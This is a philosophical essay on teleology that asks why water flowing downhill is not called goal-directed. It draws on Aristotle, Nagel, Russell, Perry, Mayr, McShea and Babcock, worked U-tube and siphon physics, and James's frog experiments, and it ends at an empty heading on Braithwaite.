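# Explaining behaviour by its ends or by its causes: why water is not called purposive

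## Explaining by causes and explaining by ends

There are two common ways to explain why something behaves as it does. A causal explanation cites earlier events or states and the laws or mechanisms by which they produced the behaviour, while a teleological explanation cites the end that the behaviour serves. The German philosopher Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over how the two kinds of explanation fit together and which things have ends at all. Nearly everyone agrees that people and cats have ends and that rivers do not, but machines made the question harder. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) traces the modern interest in goals to the 1940s and partly to the spread of self-correcting devices such as thermostats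 and heat-seeking missiles, which hold a temperature or pursue a target much as an animal might.

A causal explanation of why a cat crossed a yard is that light from a mouse by the far wall reached the cat's eyes, signals ran from the eyes to the brain and down the spinal cord, and the leg muscles contracted in a certain order. A teleological explanation is that the cat crossed the yard to reach the mouse. Both are true, and they don't contradict each other because they answer different questions. Bertrand Russell drew the distinction in 1946, in a passage that Ernst von Glasersfeld quotes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Russell wrote that someone who asks "why?" about an event may want to know what purpose it served, or what earlier circumstances caused it. He added that experience had shown that only the question about earlier circumstances leads to scientific knowledge.

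That verdict looks too harsh for biology. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that biologists in the 1960s asked what the thymus, a gland in the chest, is for, and that their answers led to important work in immunology. Phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" appear throughout the life sciences, and each relates a means to an end.

An end state is the condition that a process regularly finishes in or maintains, whether or not anyone would call it a goal. A lake at the foot of a hill is an end state of the rain that fell higher up. A goal-directed process is directed to its end state in a further sense that distinguishes a cat or a homing missile from a falling stone. Nobody has settled what that sense is. "Purposive" is a synonym for "goal-directed", though some authors keep it for behaviour with a conscious or represented aim.

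### Final causes

Aristotle gave the first systematic account of explanation by ends. He held that a "why" question can have four kinds of answer, which translators call the four causes, although "explanatory factors" would be closer to his meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with the casting of a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause, its shape is the formal cause, and the art of bronze-casting is the efficient cause, the source of the change. The statue itself is the final cause, the end for which the sculptor makes the mould and melts and pours the metal, and the order of these steps makes no sense without reference to it.

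Explaining by ends does not require a mind in nature. Aristotle named the art of casting, rather than the individual sculptor, as the efficient cause of a statue so that the explanation would not depend on anyone's beliefs or desires. He could then explain processes that involve neither, such as the growth of teeth, in the same way.

Aristotle's test case was teeth, which he contrasted with rain. Warm air rises, cools, turns to water and comes down. The rain may feed the corn or spoil the harvest, but it does not fall for the sake of either. Aristotle imagined an opponent who explains teeth the same way: the front ones happen to grow sharp and the back ones broad, and animals with such teeth survive. He replied that coincidence cannot explain a regular connection. Since teeth regularly grow in this arrangement and it regularly suits the animal's needs, he concluded that they must grow that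 way for biting and chewing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is an inference to the best available explanation, not a proof. Natural selection has since supplied a rival explanation that Aristotle did not have. He also held that the last stage of a process counts as an end only if it is the best one, and modern authors still disagree about whether ends must involve value in this way.

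### The objection from the future

The standard complaint against teleological explanation is that it seems to make a later event cause an earlier one. The cat sets off at noon and catches the mouse a minute later. If the catch explains the crossing, an event that has not yet happened seems to move the cat's legs. The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel described the belief that future events are "active agents in their own realization" as "a species of superstition", and scientists who dismiss teleology outright often have this belief in mind.

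The problem with the complaint is that the end may never come about. Tugby observes that a knife is sharp because its function is to cut, even if it lies in a drawer for ever and cuts nothing. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole when no mouse ever comes out. The cat is there to catch a mouse, but there is no future catch that could cause it to crouch. So "to catch a mouse" must describe something already true of the cat, rather than a future event that acts on the present.

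Scheffler himself used the mousehole example to press the question of what makes one end rather than another the goal. As Tugby recounts it, the cat's crouching fits both the hypothesis that it is after a mouse and the hypothesis that it is after a bird. If no animal ever appears, an observer who has only the crouching to go on cannot tell which it is after. The knife and the empty mousehole therefore rule out backward causation but leave Scheffler's question open.

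In a 1977 paper, Nagel divided accounts of goal-directedness into three kinds, which Okasha (2022) sets out and assesses in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. On the intentional view, behaviour is goal-directed when it comes from an agent who mentally represents the goal and intends to bring it about. On the program view, essentially that of the biologist Ernst Mayr, a process is goal-directed when an internal program, above all a genetic one, encodes its endpoint and guides it there. On the system-property view, which Nagel himself defended, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are organised, whether it is a person, a plant or a machine.

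Although these views disagree about much, each puts the cause before the effect. The intention precedes the act, the program exists before the process starts, and the system's organisation is already in place when a disturbance arrives. Von Glasersfeld makes the same point with household errands. A person retrieving toothpaste from behind the wash basin has a clear goal, and past experience of basins and toothpaste guides the hand. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, puts a recent form of the system-property view in mathematical terms. He treats a goal as an attractor, a state on which a system's trajectories converge, and insists that this requires no vital force, conscious intention or influence from the future.

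Nagel rejected the intentional view because it cannot cover a tadpole that develops into a frog, since nothing in the tadpole's genetic material much resembles a desire or a belief. He thought the program view was too broad, because the knee jerk is a programmed response and few people would call it goal-directed. His main complaint against programs was that nobody can see them. People judge that a process has a goal by watching it, so he concluded that the judgement must rest on something other than the program. Patrick Suppes agreed in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*. Okasha disagrees, and he seems to be right. People can recognise a goal-directed process by watching it even if what makes it goal-directed is something they cannot see, just as they can recognise gold by its colour although its colour is not what makes it gold. Okasha doubts Mayr's view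 for a different reason, which is that genes respond to their surroundings at every stage of development, and "program" is at best a metaphor for that.

A second objection, after the one about time, is that if something present does all the causing, a complete causal explanation makes the teleological one superfluous. Richard Taylor argued this in 1950 against the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. An example from the British theorist Gerd Sommerhoff gives some reason to resist the argument. Once a rat has learned its way through a maze to the food, an experimenter can flood the maze and the rat will swim to the food box. The muscle movements of swimming have little in common with those of running, so a causal explanation that listed only the movements of the dry run would be accurate but would not tell us what the rat does when the maze is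 flooded. "It goes to the food" covers both cases. Knowing the end therefore helps someone who lacks a full causal account to predict what the rat will do. This does not show that ends are anything over and above causes, since a complete enough account of the rat's brain would presumably predict the swimming too.

### Goals and functions

The function of a thing is what it is for. Hearts and antlers have functions, but Okasha remarks that it makes no sense to ask what the goal of a stag's antlers is, because goals belong to activities and processes, and antlers do not do anything by themselves. When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two usually coincide. For example, attracting mates is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance.

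The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of a behaviour can differ from its function, using the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. Giometto (2015) describes the daily migration of plant-like plankton as the largest migration on Earth by biomass. Wright held that the goal of the plankton's movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since the supply normally varies with sunlight.

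Wright thought that experimenters could establish the goal with artificial light, and marine biologists have built suitable equipment. *Experimental observations on the vertical migrations of plankton animals* describes a transparent circular tube, four feet across and mounted upright like a wheel. The experimenter fills it with water, puts in a single animal and turns the wheel by hand as the animal swims, so that the animal stays opposite a fixed point and never runs out of tube. Screens under an overhead lamp vary the light from bright daylight to darkness. If the animal swims up when the experimenter dims the lamp and down when the lamp brightens, with nothing else in the water changed, then its swimming regulates the light it receives.

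Wright's distinction is right even though some of his biology is wrong. According to Okasha, light is indeed the main cue to which the plankton respond, but the oxygen supply is unlikely to be the benefit. Biologists have several hypotheses about the benefit, and the leading one is that the movement keeps the plankton away from predators. This correction doesn't change Wright's conclusion. An animal alone in the wheel has no predators to avoid, so if it still follows the lamp, it is pursuing the goal without getting the benefit.

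Okasha qualifies the argument. Wright allowed a function to be either something that merely accompanies the goal or something that the goal brings about. But if the goal brings about a benefit, reaching the goal also helps the animal survive, so the goal could equally be called the function. Which effect a biologist calls "the" function is then partly a matter of convention. Goal and function are clearly distinct only where the benefit merely accompanies the goal, as safety from predators accompanies dim light.

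Several philosophers, including Nagel and Tugby, think that functions depend on goals. On this account, shivering has a function because it contributes to the body's goal of staying at about 37°C. If they are right, we have to define goals before we can define functions.

### Plasticity and persistence

Supporters of the system-property view tried to say it by looking at behaviour, and they picked out two marks.

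Plasticity means reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different paths. A woman who wants to be at the railway station by nine gets there from her flat or from a friend's house, on foot or by bus.

Persistence means compensating for disturbances and continuing towards the end state. Tugby defines a disturbance as something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it. For example, when a gust pushes a cyclist towards the kerb, she steers back and rides on. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, offer a thrown ball as a contrast, since it stays off course after a gust deflects it.

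Both marks can be defined without mentioning minds, wishes or purposes, which was their attraction. Anyone can check for them by watching. They also come in degrees, because every system has limits. Another of McShea and Babcock's cases is a bacterium that swims towards food. It can start anywhere in the region where the concentration of food rises, and it recovers when the water knocks it about, but only while it stays in that region.

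A bucket of water poured on a hillside runs down to the stream at the bottom, and it would do so from almost any other spot on the slope. If a stone is in the way, the water goes round it. This behaviour shows plasticity and at least something like persistence, though going round a stone may not amount to compensating for it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that a pendulum and a marble in a bowl also pass both tests, and that neither is really directed to any goal.

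The two marks may be incomplete. Nagel thought so and added a condition meant to exclude the marble. Heylighen requires attractors to be far from equilibrium, which would seem to exclude water at rest in a pond. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require a system to initiate its action in relation to a goal and bring it to a meaningful close, and water on a slope does not initiate anything. Another possibility is to keep the two marks as they are and count water as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, though only to a very small degree, and the same would presumably apply to water.

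Nagel was less sure of the distinction between goal-directed and other systems than his extra condition suggests. In a passage that Suppes reproduces in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he pointed out that natural philosophers before Newton took falling stones and rising smoke to be goal-directed because they held that bodies have natural places. He therefore left open whether the present distinction always rests on a real difference in how systems are organised, or sometimes on an observer's assumptions.

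## Water flowing downhill

A glass tube bent into a U is open at both ends and has a tap in the bend. Each arm has a cross-section of 1 square centimetre. With the tap closed, water stands 30 cm high in the left arm and 10 cm high in the right. When someone opens the tap, water flows from left to right, the two surfaces rise and fall several times, and they come to rest at 20 cm in both arms.

The potential energy of a column of water is its weight multiplied by the height of its midpoint. For a column of height h this is ½ρgAh², where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and A is the cross-section. The 30 cm column has about 44 millijoules and the 10 cm column about 5, which makes 49 in all. Two columns of 20 cm have just under 20 millijoules each, or 39 together. The water has lost about 10 millijoules because, in effect, the top 10 cm of the left column, with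 a mass of 10 grams, fell 10 cm to fill a space in the right arm. Friction turned the lost energy into heat, enough to warm the water by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

The starting levels don't affect the final levels. As long as the two arms hold 40 cubic centimetres between them, the levels are 20 + x cm in one arm and 20 − x cm in the other, and the energy in millijoules is 39.2 + 0.098x², which is lowest when x is zero. Water starting at 35 and 5 cm has more energy, about 61 millijoules, than water starting at 21 and 19 cm, but in both cases it settles at 20 cm in each arm. The speed at which the tap opens doesn't affect the final levels either.

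The weight of the water in each arm presses on the water in the bend, and the taller column presses harder, so nothing has to steer the water to this level.

| Left level | Right level | Pressure from the left column | Pressure from the right column | Net push on the water in the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 10 cm | 2,940 pascals | 980 pascals | 0.20 newtons to the right |
| 25 cm | 15 cm | 2,450 pascals | 1,470 pascals | 0.10 newtons to the right |
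| 20 cm | 20 cm | 1,960 pascals | 1,960 pascals | none |
| 17 cm | 23 cm | 1,670 pascals | 2,260 pascals | 0.06 newtons to the left |

The water is still moving when the levels become equal, so it overshoots. The right column then presses harder and pushes it back. If the bend is short, each full swing takes a little under a second, and friction makes the swings smaller until they stop. Without friction, the swings would go on for ever, and 20 cm would only be their midpoint. Someone who knew the pressures, the speed and the friction at one moment could calculate the water's motion step by step until it stops, without treating 20 cm as a level the water has to reach.

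In a stream, the slope under each bit of water and the pressure of the water around it determine where that water goes next, and a lake a kilometre further down has no influence on it.

### Explaining an end state without a goal

One way to explain why the water stands at 20 cm in both arms is to recount what happened after the tap opened. Another is to point out that 40 cubic centimetres of water in such a tube will settle at 20 cm whatever the starting levels were. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) discusses explanations of this second kind, which cover every starting point. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes an example Sober took from population genetics, in which a population contains two traits and natural selection favours whichever is rarer. Unless one of the traits is missing, the population moves to a certain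 stable mixture and returns to it after any small change. A biologist can therefore explain the mixture without knowing what it was at the start.

*Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a more everyday example, explaining the temperature of a cup of coffee by the temperature of the office and the fact that the coffee has been sitting there for hours. The coffee would reach the same temperature from many starting points, such as 60°C or 90°C, yet nobody thinks that it cools in order to match the room.

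An equilibrium explanation uses the forces and the range of possible starting points to explain the end state. A teleological explanation would use the end state to explain the flow, on which the water moved right because moving right would bring it to 20 cm. The physics of the U-tube does not support that claim. The water moved right because the left column was heavier, and it would have done so even if a second tap had been about to close and stop it at 24 cm. An explanation is therefore not teleological just because the system reaches a fixed end state from many starting points.

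Philosophers disagree about whether equilibrium explanations are causal. Sober thought they posed a problem for the view that explaining an event means giving information about its causes, because "disjunctions of causal scenarios will sometimes fail to say what the cause is". Pendergraft replies that these explanations do give causal information, though of a less specific kind, because they describe constraints on how the system can behave and which factors must be present for it to reach equilibrium. That seems right for the U-tube, where the explanation using the x² formula fails if either gravity or an open bend is missing. But even if Sober were right that equilibrium explanations name no particular cause, it wouldn't follow that they name an end.

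Pendergraft also reports Sober's distinction between global and local equilibria. A system reaches a global equilibrium from any starting point, but a local one only from some. The level state of the U-tube is a global equilibrium for a given amount of water. The lake at the foot of a hill is only a local equilibrium for rain, because rain that falls on the far side of the ridge ends up somewhere else.

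### Russell's rivers

In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell (1921) asked what observable behaviour leads people to say that an animal desires something. A hungry animal moves about in ways likely to get it food, continues until it has eaten, and then rests for a while. Russell identified two features that broadly distinguish such behaviour from the motions of dead matter. The animal's actions are suited to producing a certain result, and they continue until that result occurs.

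He admitted that dead matter sometimes has the marks too. Water keeps moving until it reaches the sea or "a place from which it cannot issue without going uphill", so one might say that it wishes to reach such a place while it flows. He thought people don't say so because "we can account for the behaviour of water by the laws of ...". If we knew more about animals, he added, we might find that physical and chemical reactions account for their behaviour as well, and we might then stop attributing desires to them.

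Animals can also lack the marks of purposive behaviour. A boy may frighten off a bird on its way to eat someone's peas, and if this happened often enough, an observer would have trouble seeing what the bird was after. An animal falling over a cliff struggles in the air, but its centre of gravity moves exactly as it would if the animal were dead. If the fall kills it, its restless movement ends in rest, just as a hungry animal's does when it finds food. Russell gave two reasons why nobody says that the falling animal desired to hit the ground. The fall is obviously mechanical, and an animal that survives one tends not to repeat the experience.

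Russell therefore defined a "behaviour-cycle" as a series of voluntary or reflex movements of an animal that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle intervenes. The "purpose" of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of rest. The animal "desires" this purpose while the cycle is under way. Russell insisted that the words should have no further meaning.

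The definitions exclude rivers only because they mention animals. A river otherwise meets the main conditions as well as a hungry dog does. Russell accepted something close to this when he said that, to outside observation, the difference between animals and dead matter is one of degree and not very precise.

Russell's corollary is hard to reconcile with these definitions. If a purpose is the result that ends a behaviour-cycle, a chemist who explains every step of the cycle has not removed the purpose. The dog still searches until it finds food and then lies down. Russell could reply that the chemist has turned every movement into an "accident", which Russell defined as the intervention of purely physical laws causing mechanical movements. But then a dog that walks to its bowl would be no different from a dog that slips on the kitchen floor. The two plainly differ, and a good chemical theory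 of dogs would have to include that difference.

The corollary has some historical support, since few people after Newton still treated falling stones as goal-directed. But machines are a problem for it. The engineers who build a homing torpedo know how every part works, and they still say that it is seeking the ship. Daniel Dennett has since objected that someone with complete physical knowledge of people would still miss real patterns in their behaviour if she never thought of them as having beliefs and desires.

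Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, uses a thought experiment to test the corollary. Suppose someone discovers a new law of nature that predicts, with almost perfect mathematical precision, how microbes find food. Microbes would then look mechanical, much like falling rocks, but they would swim exactly as before, with the same plasticity and persistence. Babcock concludes that the law would make their behaviour less mysterious but no less goal-directed.

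I find this a convincing reply to Russell, as far as it goes, because whether a microbe has a goal should not depend on what people know about it.

Russell may still be right about how people talk. Knowing the physics of water may well be part of why nobody is tempted to say that a river wants to reach the sea. But it cannot be the whole reason, because people who know the physics of a torpedo are still tempted to say that it wants to reach its target.

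### Tendencies and programs

Four years before Russell's book, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had asked in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* whether having a tendency is enough to have a purpose. He thought that people speak of a tendency when a process leads to something they find remarkable. A moving body "tends" to rest, and cooling water "tends" to become ice. But the same law applies equally to every stage of the process, so the body doesn't slow down for the sake of the moment of rest any more than for the sake of any moment just before it.

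The U-tube illustrates his point. The left level passes through 24 cm as it falls from 30 cm to 20 cm, and the same pressures explain both the 24 cm and the 20 cm levels. People notice 20 cm because the water stops there.

Perry also objected to the idea that something outside a process can be "for" or "against" it. To say that the contour of the land favours a river's flow to the sea only means that the contour is one of the causes of the flow. One could just as reasonably say that the mass of the Earth favours the fall of a stone. He argued that an event happens for the sake of a result only if it happens because it leads to that result. The second law of thermodynamics, under which energy gradually becomes unusable, would describe a purpose only if each change of energy happened at least partly because it was a step towards that condition.

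Perry also distinguished a tendency to reach equilibrium from a tendency to maintain it. A clock that runs down reaches equilibrium, while one that rewinds itself whenever its spring goes slack maintains a state, as an organism does. Perry wrote the pattern as O + E − R = O, where O is the organism's normal state, E is the effect of the environment and R is a response that cancels it. A candle flame returns to its old shape after a gust of wind, but it does not fit the pattern because it does nothing to counteract the gust. Its original causes operate as before once the gust is over. Perry said the same of whirlpools and waterfalls. A house with a furnace and a thermostat does fit, because the furnace burns more fuel when the house gets cold.

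Water arguably does act against a disturbance, although Perry suggests it does not. If someone blows steadily into the left arm of the U-tube and pushes the levels to 15 and 25 cm, the taller column pushes back, and it pushes harder the further it rises. The water differs from the thermostat in where the energy comes from. Pushing the levels 5 cm from the middle stores about 2.5 millijoules in the water, and that energy drives it back when the person stops blowing. Perry required a system to have its own reserve of energy, which a disturbance merely releases. The furnace has such a reserve in its fuel, but the water has none. The water also does not keep to a set level. If someone pours in another 10 cubic centimetres, it settles at 25 cm in both arms and stays there.

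Perry thought that even the thermostat did not have a purpose in the full sense. It responds to the temperature by a fixed rule, and he thought that a response occurs because of its result only if the result itself makes the difference to whether it occurs. He did not object to calling the set temperature "good" for the house, but he preferred to keep such words for behaviour that can be modified.

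Ernst Mayr, who held the program view of goals, called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end simply by following physical laws, as a rock does when it falls down a well or a hot iron bar does when it cools. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) quotes him as saying that a "teleonomic" process, by contrast, "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". By this distinction, a salmon's return to its home stream is teleonomic, but the flow of the stream is teleomatic.

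Mayr's word describes water well, but following physical laws cannot be why water is not purposive, since salmon follow them too. Okasha reports a similar objection from Nagel, who said that if Mayr consistently excluded automatic processes, he would have to exclude the workings of a clock, which he wanted to include. Mayr must therefore rely on the program alone to distinguish the salmon from the stream. He did not think that negative feedback, in which a system uses its error to correct itself, could distinguish them instead. He held that feedback only makes a process more precise, and that what matters is a mechanism that starts the process.

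Water clearly contains no instructions for reaching the sea. The shape of the tube and the amount of water together fix the level at 20 cm. If that counted as a kind of encoding, the shape of every bowl and ditch would be a program. Mayr avoided this result by requiring that an organism's program have evolved.

### Dams, siphons and hollows

Water can get round obstacles, although people sometimes say that it differs from animals because it can't. If a landslide dams a river, the water behind the dam rises, perhaps for months, until it spills over the top or through a lower gap in the side of the valley, if there is one. Someone watching a speeded-up film of the valley might think the water had been looking for a way out.

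The surface of a lake is nearly level and rises everywhere at once, so the water reaches the lowest gap first. The lake rises because the river keeps bringing in water from higher ground. This incoming water pushes some of the water near the dam up, but it has come down further than that water rises.

A siphon is a better case because the water climbs before it descends. Suppose a hose full of water runs from a tank, over a ridge 50 cm above the water's surface, and down to an outlet 1 metre below that surface. The tank drains over the ridge. Each kilogram of water needs about 5 joules to climb the 50 cm and gives up about 15 joules on the way down. The water in the long outer leg outweighs the water in the short rising part, which lowers the pressure at the top of the hose, and the atmosphere pushes more water up from the tank. At sea level this usually works for ridges up to about 10 metres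 high.

Somebody has to fill the hose first. If air gets in at the top, the water on one side runs back into the tank and the water on the other side runs out. The flow then stops, even though the outlet is still a metre lower than the surface of the water in the tank.

Rainwater may collect in a hollow near the edge of a cliff, with the rim only 10 cm above the water and a 100-metre drop beyond it. A kilogram of water would need about 1 joule to get over the rim and would then release nearly 1,000 joules as it fell. The water stays in the hollow until more rain raises it to the rim or the sun evaporates it. Filling in the whole valley beyond the cliff would not change how the water behaves, because the drop has no influence on it. William James similarly observed that air bubbles stay under an upturned jar although there is a way round the rim.

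Water gets past an obstacle if and only if there is a route along which the total energy keeps falling. In a full siphon, the rising water is joined to heavier water that is already falling. In the hollow, nothing lifts the water. By Perry's standard, neither case is purposive. The height of the siphon's outlet affects the flow, but it does so through the weight of the water already in the hose.

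Nahas compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl with a mouse that goes to the bottom for a piece of cheese. The ball could not have done anything else, whereas the mouse might take fright halfway down and jump out. Nahas concludes that agents can switch between goals as well as pursue them. The difference is real, although "could not have done anything else" may overstate it, since a mouse in exactly the same state might always do the same thing too. Not everyone will like this distinction, because it puts a torpedo with one fixed target in the same class as the ball. Nahas accepts this and doubts whether a torpedo has a goal at all.

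The hollow raises another difficulty for Russell's example of rivers. If water desired the sea, the water in a mountain lake would have failed to reach it. Russell avoided this conclusion by adding that water may also stop in a place it could leave only by going uphill. But then water cannot fail, because any place where it comes to rest on the ground counts as its goal, whereas a cat looking for food can go hungry. If every possible outcome counts as success, we learn from the supposed goal only that the water will stop somewhere low.

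### The case for calling water goal-directed

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock think that most of this argument rests on the mistaken assumption that water and bacteria must belong to separate categories. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that all seemingly goal-directed systems have the same organisation, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that directs it. His examples include thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos, people and the evolutionary process.

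McShea and Babcock call the larger structure a field. For the bacterium swimming to food, the field is the chemical gradient that spreads out from the food. Babcock holds that this gradient explains both the plasticity and the persistence of the swimming, because it surrounds the bacterium wherever it is. Without the gradient, the bacterium would not head in any particular direction. The theory also avoids the problem of future causes, because the field is already there.

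All of this applies to water. Gravity acts on a raindrop wherever it lands in a valley, and if a boulder turns a stream aside, gravity and the slope of the ground are still there on the other side. Babcock and McShea argue that taking a goal-directed system apart into its mechanisms has never been enough to make sense of it, and that a theory needs fields as well. For example, nobody could tell from the molecules of a raindrop in southern Germany whether it will end up in the North Sea or the Black Sea, because that depends on which side of a watershed it falls.

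Their strongest argument is about consistency. Newton's physics changed how people saw falling rocks without changing the rocks. If it would be wrong to stop attributing a goal to the microbe once someone discovered the law of its swimming, it is hard to see why it was right to stop attributing one to the rock once Newton explained its fall. Babcock thinks goal-directedness consists in fields, so he finds it ironic that the idea of a field, which Faraday introduced and Maxwell developed, made so many things in physics seem to have no ends.

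Babcock adds that attempts to define ends so that non-living things have none tend to fail. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, for example, hold that a system has ends if its parts maintain one another, as the organs of an animal do. Hurricanes and the water cycle also keep themselves going to some extent, so Mossio and Bich distinguish mere cycles, which depend mostly on outside conditions, from the closed organisation of living things. They leave open whether some non-living systems help to maintain themselves, and allow that any that do would have ends of a very different kind. Babcock sees no reason to treat this as a problem. He suspects that people want a sharp line because they are convinced that life is special, and points out that biologists have no agreed definition of life with which to draw one.

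Babcock makes a similar case about functions, using stones on a beach. Waves grind soft stones away faster than hard ones, so the hard ones last longer. If lasting longer is a kind of selection, then hardness seems to have a function for the stones. The philosopher Justin Garson objected that stones do not interact enough to form a population. Pierrick Bourrat replied with Darwin's example of two plants at the edge of a desert, where a drought can select between them even if they never compete. Babcock sides with Bourrat and argues that minerals have functions too. In this example, the waves are part of the field that directs the stones, whereas water flowing downhill is the thing being directed.

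None of this makes water very purposive. Babcock's rule of thumb is that a thing is more goal-directed the more it can depart from its path and return to it. A falling rock can hardly depart from its path. A ball circling in a bowl has a little more freedom, and a torpedo has much more. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, says that goal-directedness arises when freedom and direction from above are in balance. Water running down a steep gully is almost entirely under direction, so it would be only very slightly goal-directed. A river that wanders across a plain might be somewhat more goal-directed.

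If water flowing downhill counts as goal-directed, so does almost everything, because every loose object on Earth is in a gravitational field. Saying that something has a goal then tells us little unless we know to what degree, which is hard to settle. Rain can start anywhere in a river basin a thousand kilometres wide and reach the same mouth, whereas a bacterium has to start within a short distance of its food. If the range of starting points were the measure, the river would be far more goal-directed than the bacterium. McShea and Babcock need their notion of freedom to prevent this, but it is not clear how to compare a river's freedom with a bacterium's.

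McShea's own judgements are also hard to reconcile. To explain how a larger thing can direct a smaller one, he describes a helium balloon that someone moves 3 cm to the left. Each atom inside keeps bouncing around, but on average it ends up 3 cm further left. McShea says we would not want to call the atom teleological. Yet the balloon carries the atom along wherever the atom starts and whatever it bumps into. If a bowl gives a ball a small degree of goal-directedness, a balloon should presumably give an atom some too.

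One could avoid these problems by adding a condition, as Mark Bedau does when he requires that the end be good for something. But McShea and Babcock's theory also tends to hide a difference between the fields themselves. Gravity pulls the water downhill, whereas the chemical gradient does not pull the bacterium, which detects the chemicals and swims with its own energy. A dead bacterium in the same gradient would only drift. By contrast, the centre of gravity of Russell's falling animal follows the same path whether the animal is alive or dead. Babcock can say that the bacterium is just a more complicated case of direction by a field, and in a sense it is. But unlike gravity, which moves the water without any response from it, the gradient directs only things that can respond to it.

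## A frog looking for air: one end, many means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James used air bubbles and a frog to show how the behaviour of living things differs from that of lifeless ones. Air blown through a tube into the bottom of a pail of water rises in bubbles and escapes at the surface. If an upturned jar full of water is in the way, the bubbles stay trapped under the glass, although a short movement down and around the rim would free them. A frog at the bottom of the pail also swims straight up when it runs short of breath, and the jar stops it too, but the frog then explores, comes back down, finds the rim and surfaces outside the jar.

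James's other pair of examples was iron filings with a magnet and Romeo with Juliet. The filings move straight to the magnet, and Romeo goes to Juliet just as directly if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the poles of the magnet, the filings press against it for ever and never go round the edge, whereas Romeo climbs a wall or finds another way past it. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". With the filings the path is fixed, and whether it leads to the magnet is a matter of accident.

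This suggests a simple test, which is to change the circumstances and see whether the outcome changes too. It does with lifeless materials, but an intelligent agent acts differently to reach the same outcome. James's explanation was that the agent has an idea of the end beforehand, and that this idea helps determine what it does.

The contrast is real but less sharp than the examples suggest. Water pushes a bubble of 1 cubic centimetre upwards with a force of about 0.01 newtons, so moving the bubble 10 cm down to the rim would take about 1 millijoule. Nothing in the pail supplies that energy, whereas the frog's muscles supply the energy it needs. If someone keeps blowing through the tube, though, the trapped air fills the jar down to the rim and later bubbles escape round it. The frog can't escape if the rim of the jar rests flat on the bottom of the pail. Both the bubbles and the frog reach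 the air in some circumstances but not others, and the frog succeeds in more of them.

### Mind in a frog's spinal cord

James also called the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality". He thought people deny that sticks and stones have minds because these objects move only when pushed and show no sign of choice.

James knew that a useful result does not prove intelligence. Digestion and plant growth are useful, and most people suppose that they happen automatically. So to show that a part of the nervous system is intelligent, a physiologist has to alter the machinery and find that the useful result still occurs. James's stock example was a headless frog, which has a spinal cord but no brain. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the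 frog will often wipe the acid off with its left foot.

The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the English writer George Henry Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. They argued that if the irritated skin merely set off the right leg, as each trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun fires only its own barrel, then cutting off the right foot would leave the stump waving in the air and wouldn't make the left leg move. But if the leg moved in order to remove the acid, the frog would naturally try something else when the easiest method failed, and keep trying until something worked.

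A machine can reach a fixed end by varying its means, which is the feature that seems to put Pflüger's frog among the things with minds by James's criterion. A cellar may have two pumps, wired so that the second starts if water is still on the floor a minute after the first came on. If someone breaks the first pump, the second dries the cellar, and nobody would conclude that the wiring has a mind. The shotgun has no such link between its barrels, so the argument shows only that the frog's cord is unlike a shotgun. When the frog's right foot is missing, the acid stays on the skin and the irritation continues. A cord in which lasting irritation on one side eventually moved the leg on the other side would produce what Pflüger saw. The behaviour is also less resourceful than it may sound, because the stump sometimes just waves in the air.

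Friedrich Goltz, another German physiologist, experimented on frogs that had lost only their cerebral hemispheres, the front part of the brain. They often came down and escaped from under a glass bell, as a healthy frog does. They could also turn over from their backs after Goltz had sewn up one leg, which takes quite different movements from the usual ones. Goltz concluded that a frog's intelligence lies in the optic lobes and the cerebellum, which he had left in place, rather than in the hemispheres.

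Together, these arguments attribute a mind to whatever part the surgeon leaves. Someone who accepts James's criterion as proof can agree with Pflüger and Lewes that a spinal cord has a mind. The alternative, which the two pumps support, is that varied means don't require a mind. James declined to discuss whether these writers had done justice to all the facts, and used their arguments only to show what sort of evidence people look for. He then adopted the criterion to decide which kinds of action his book should cover. It works well enough for that purpose, which doesn't require every action that meets the criterion to be the work of a mind.

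He also reported an argument from the philosopher Otto Liebmann that requires more than varied means. A slow clock follows the laws of mechanics just as an accurate one does, and it cannot notice that it is slow, whereas a man who says "Twice four are two" notices his mistake at once. A modern radio-controlled clock corrects itself against a time signal, so correction alone does not distinguish the man from the clock. But Liebmann meant consciousness of error, and neither the clock nor the frog's left foot gives evidence of that.

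If the frog's wiping is directed to an end, and it is still an open question whether the frog has a mind, then goal-directedness needs a definition that does not refer to minds.

### Braithwaite's variancy

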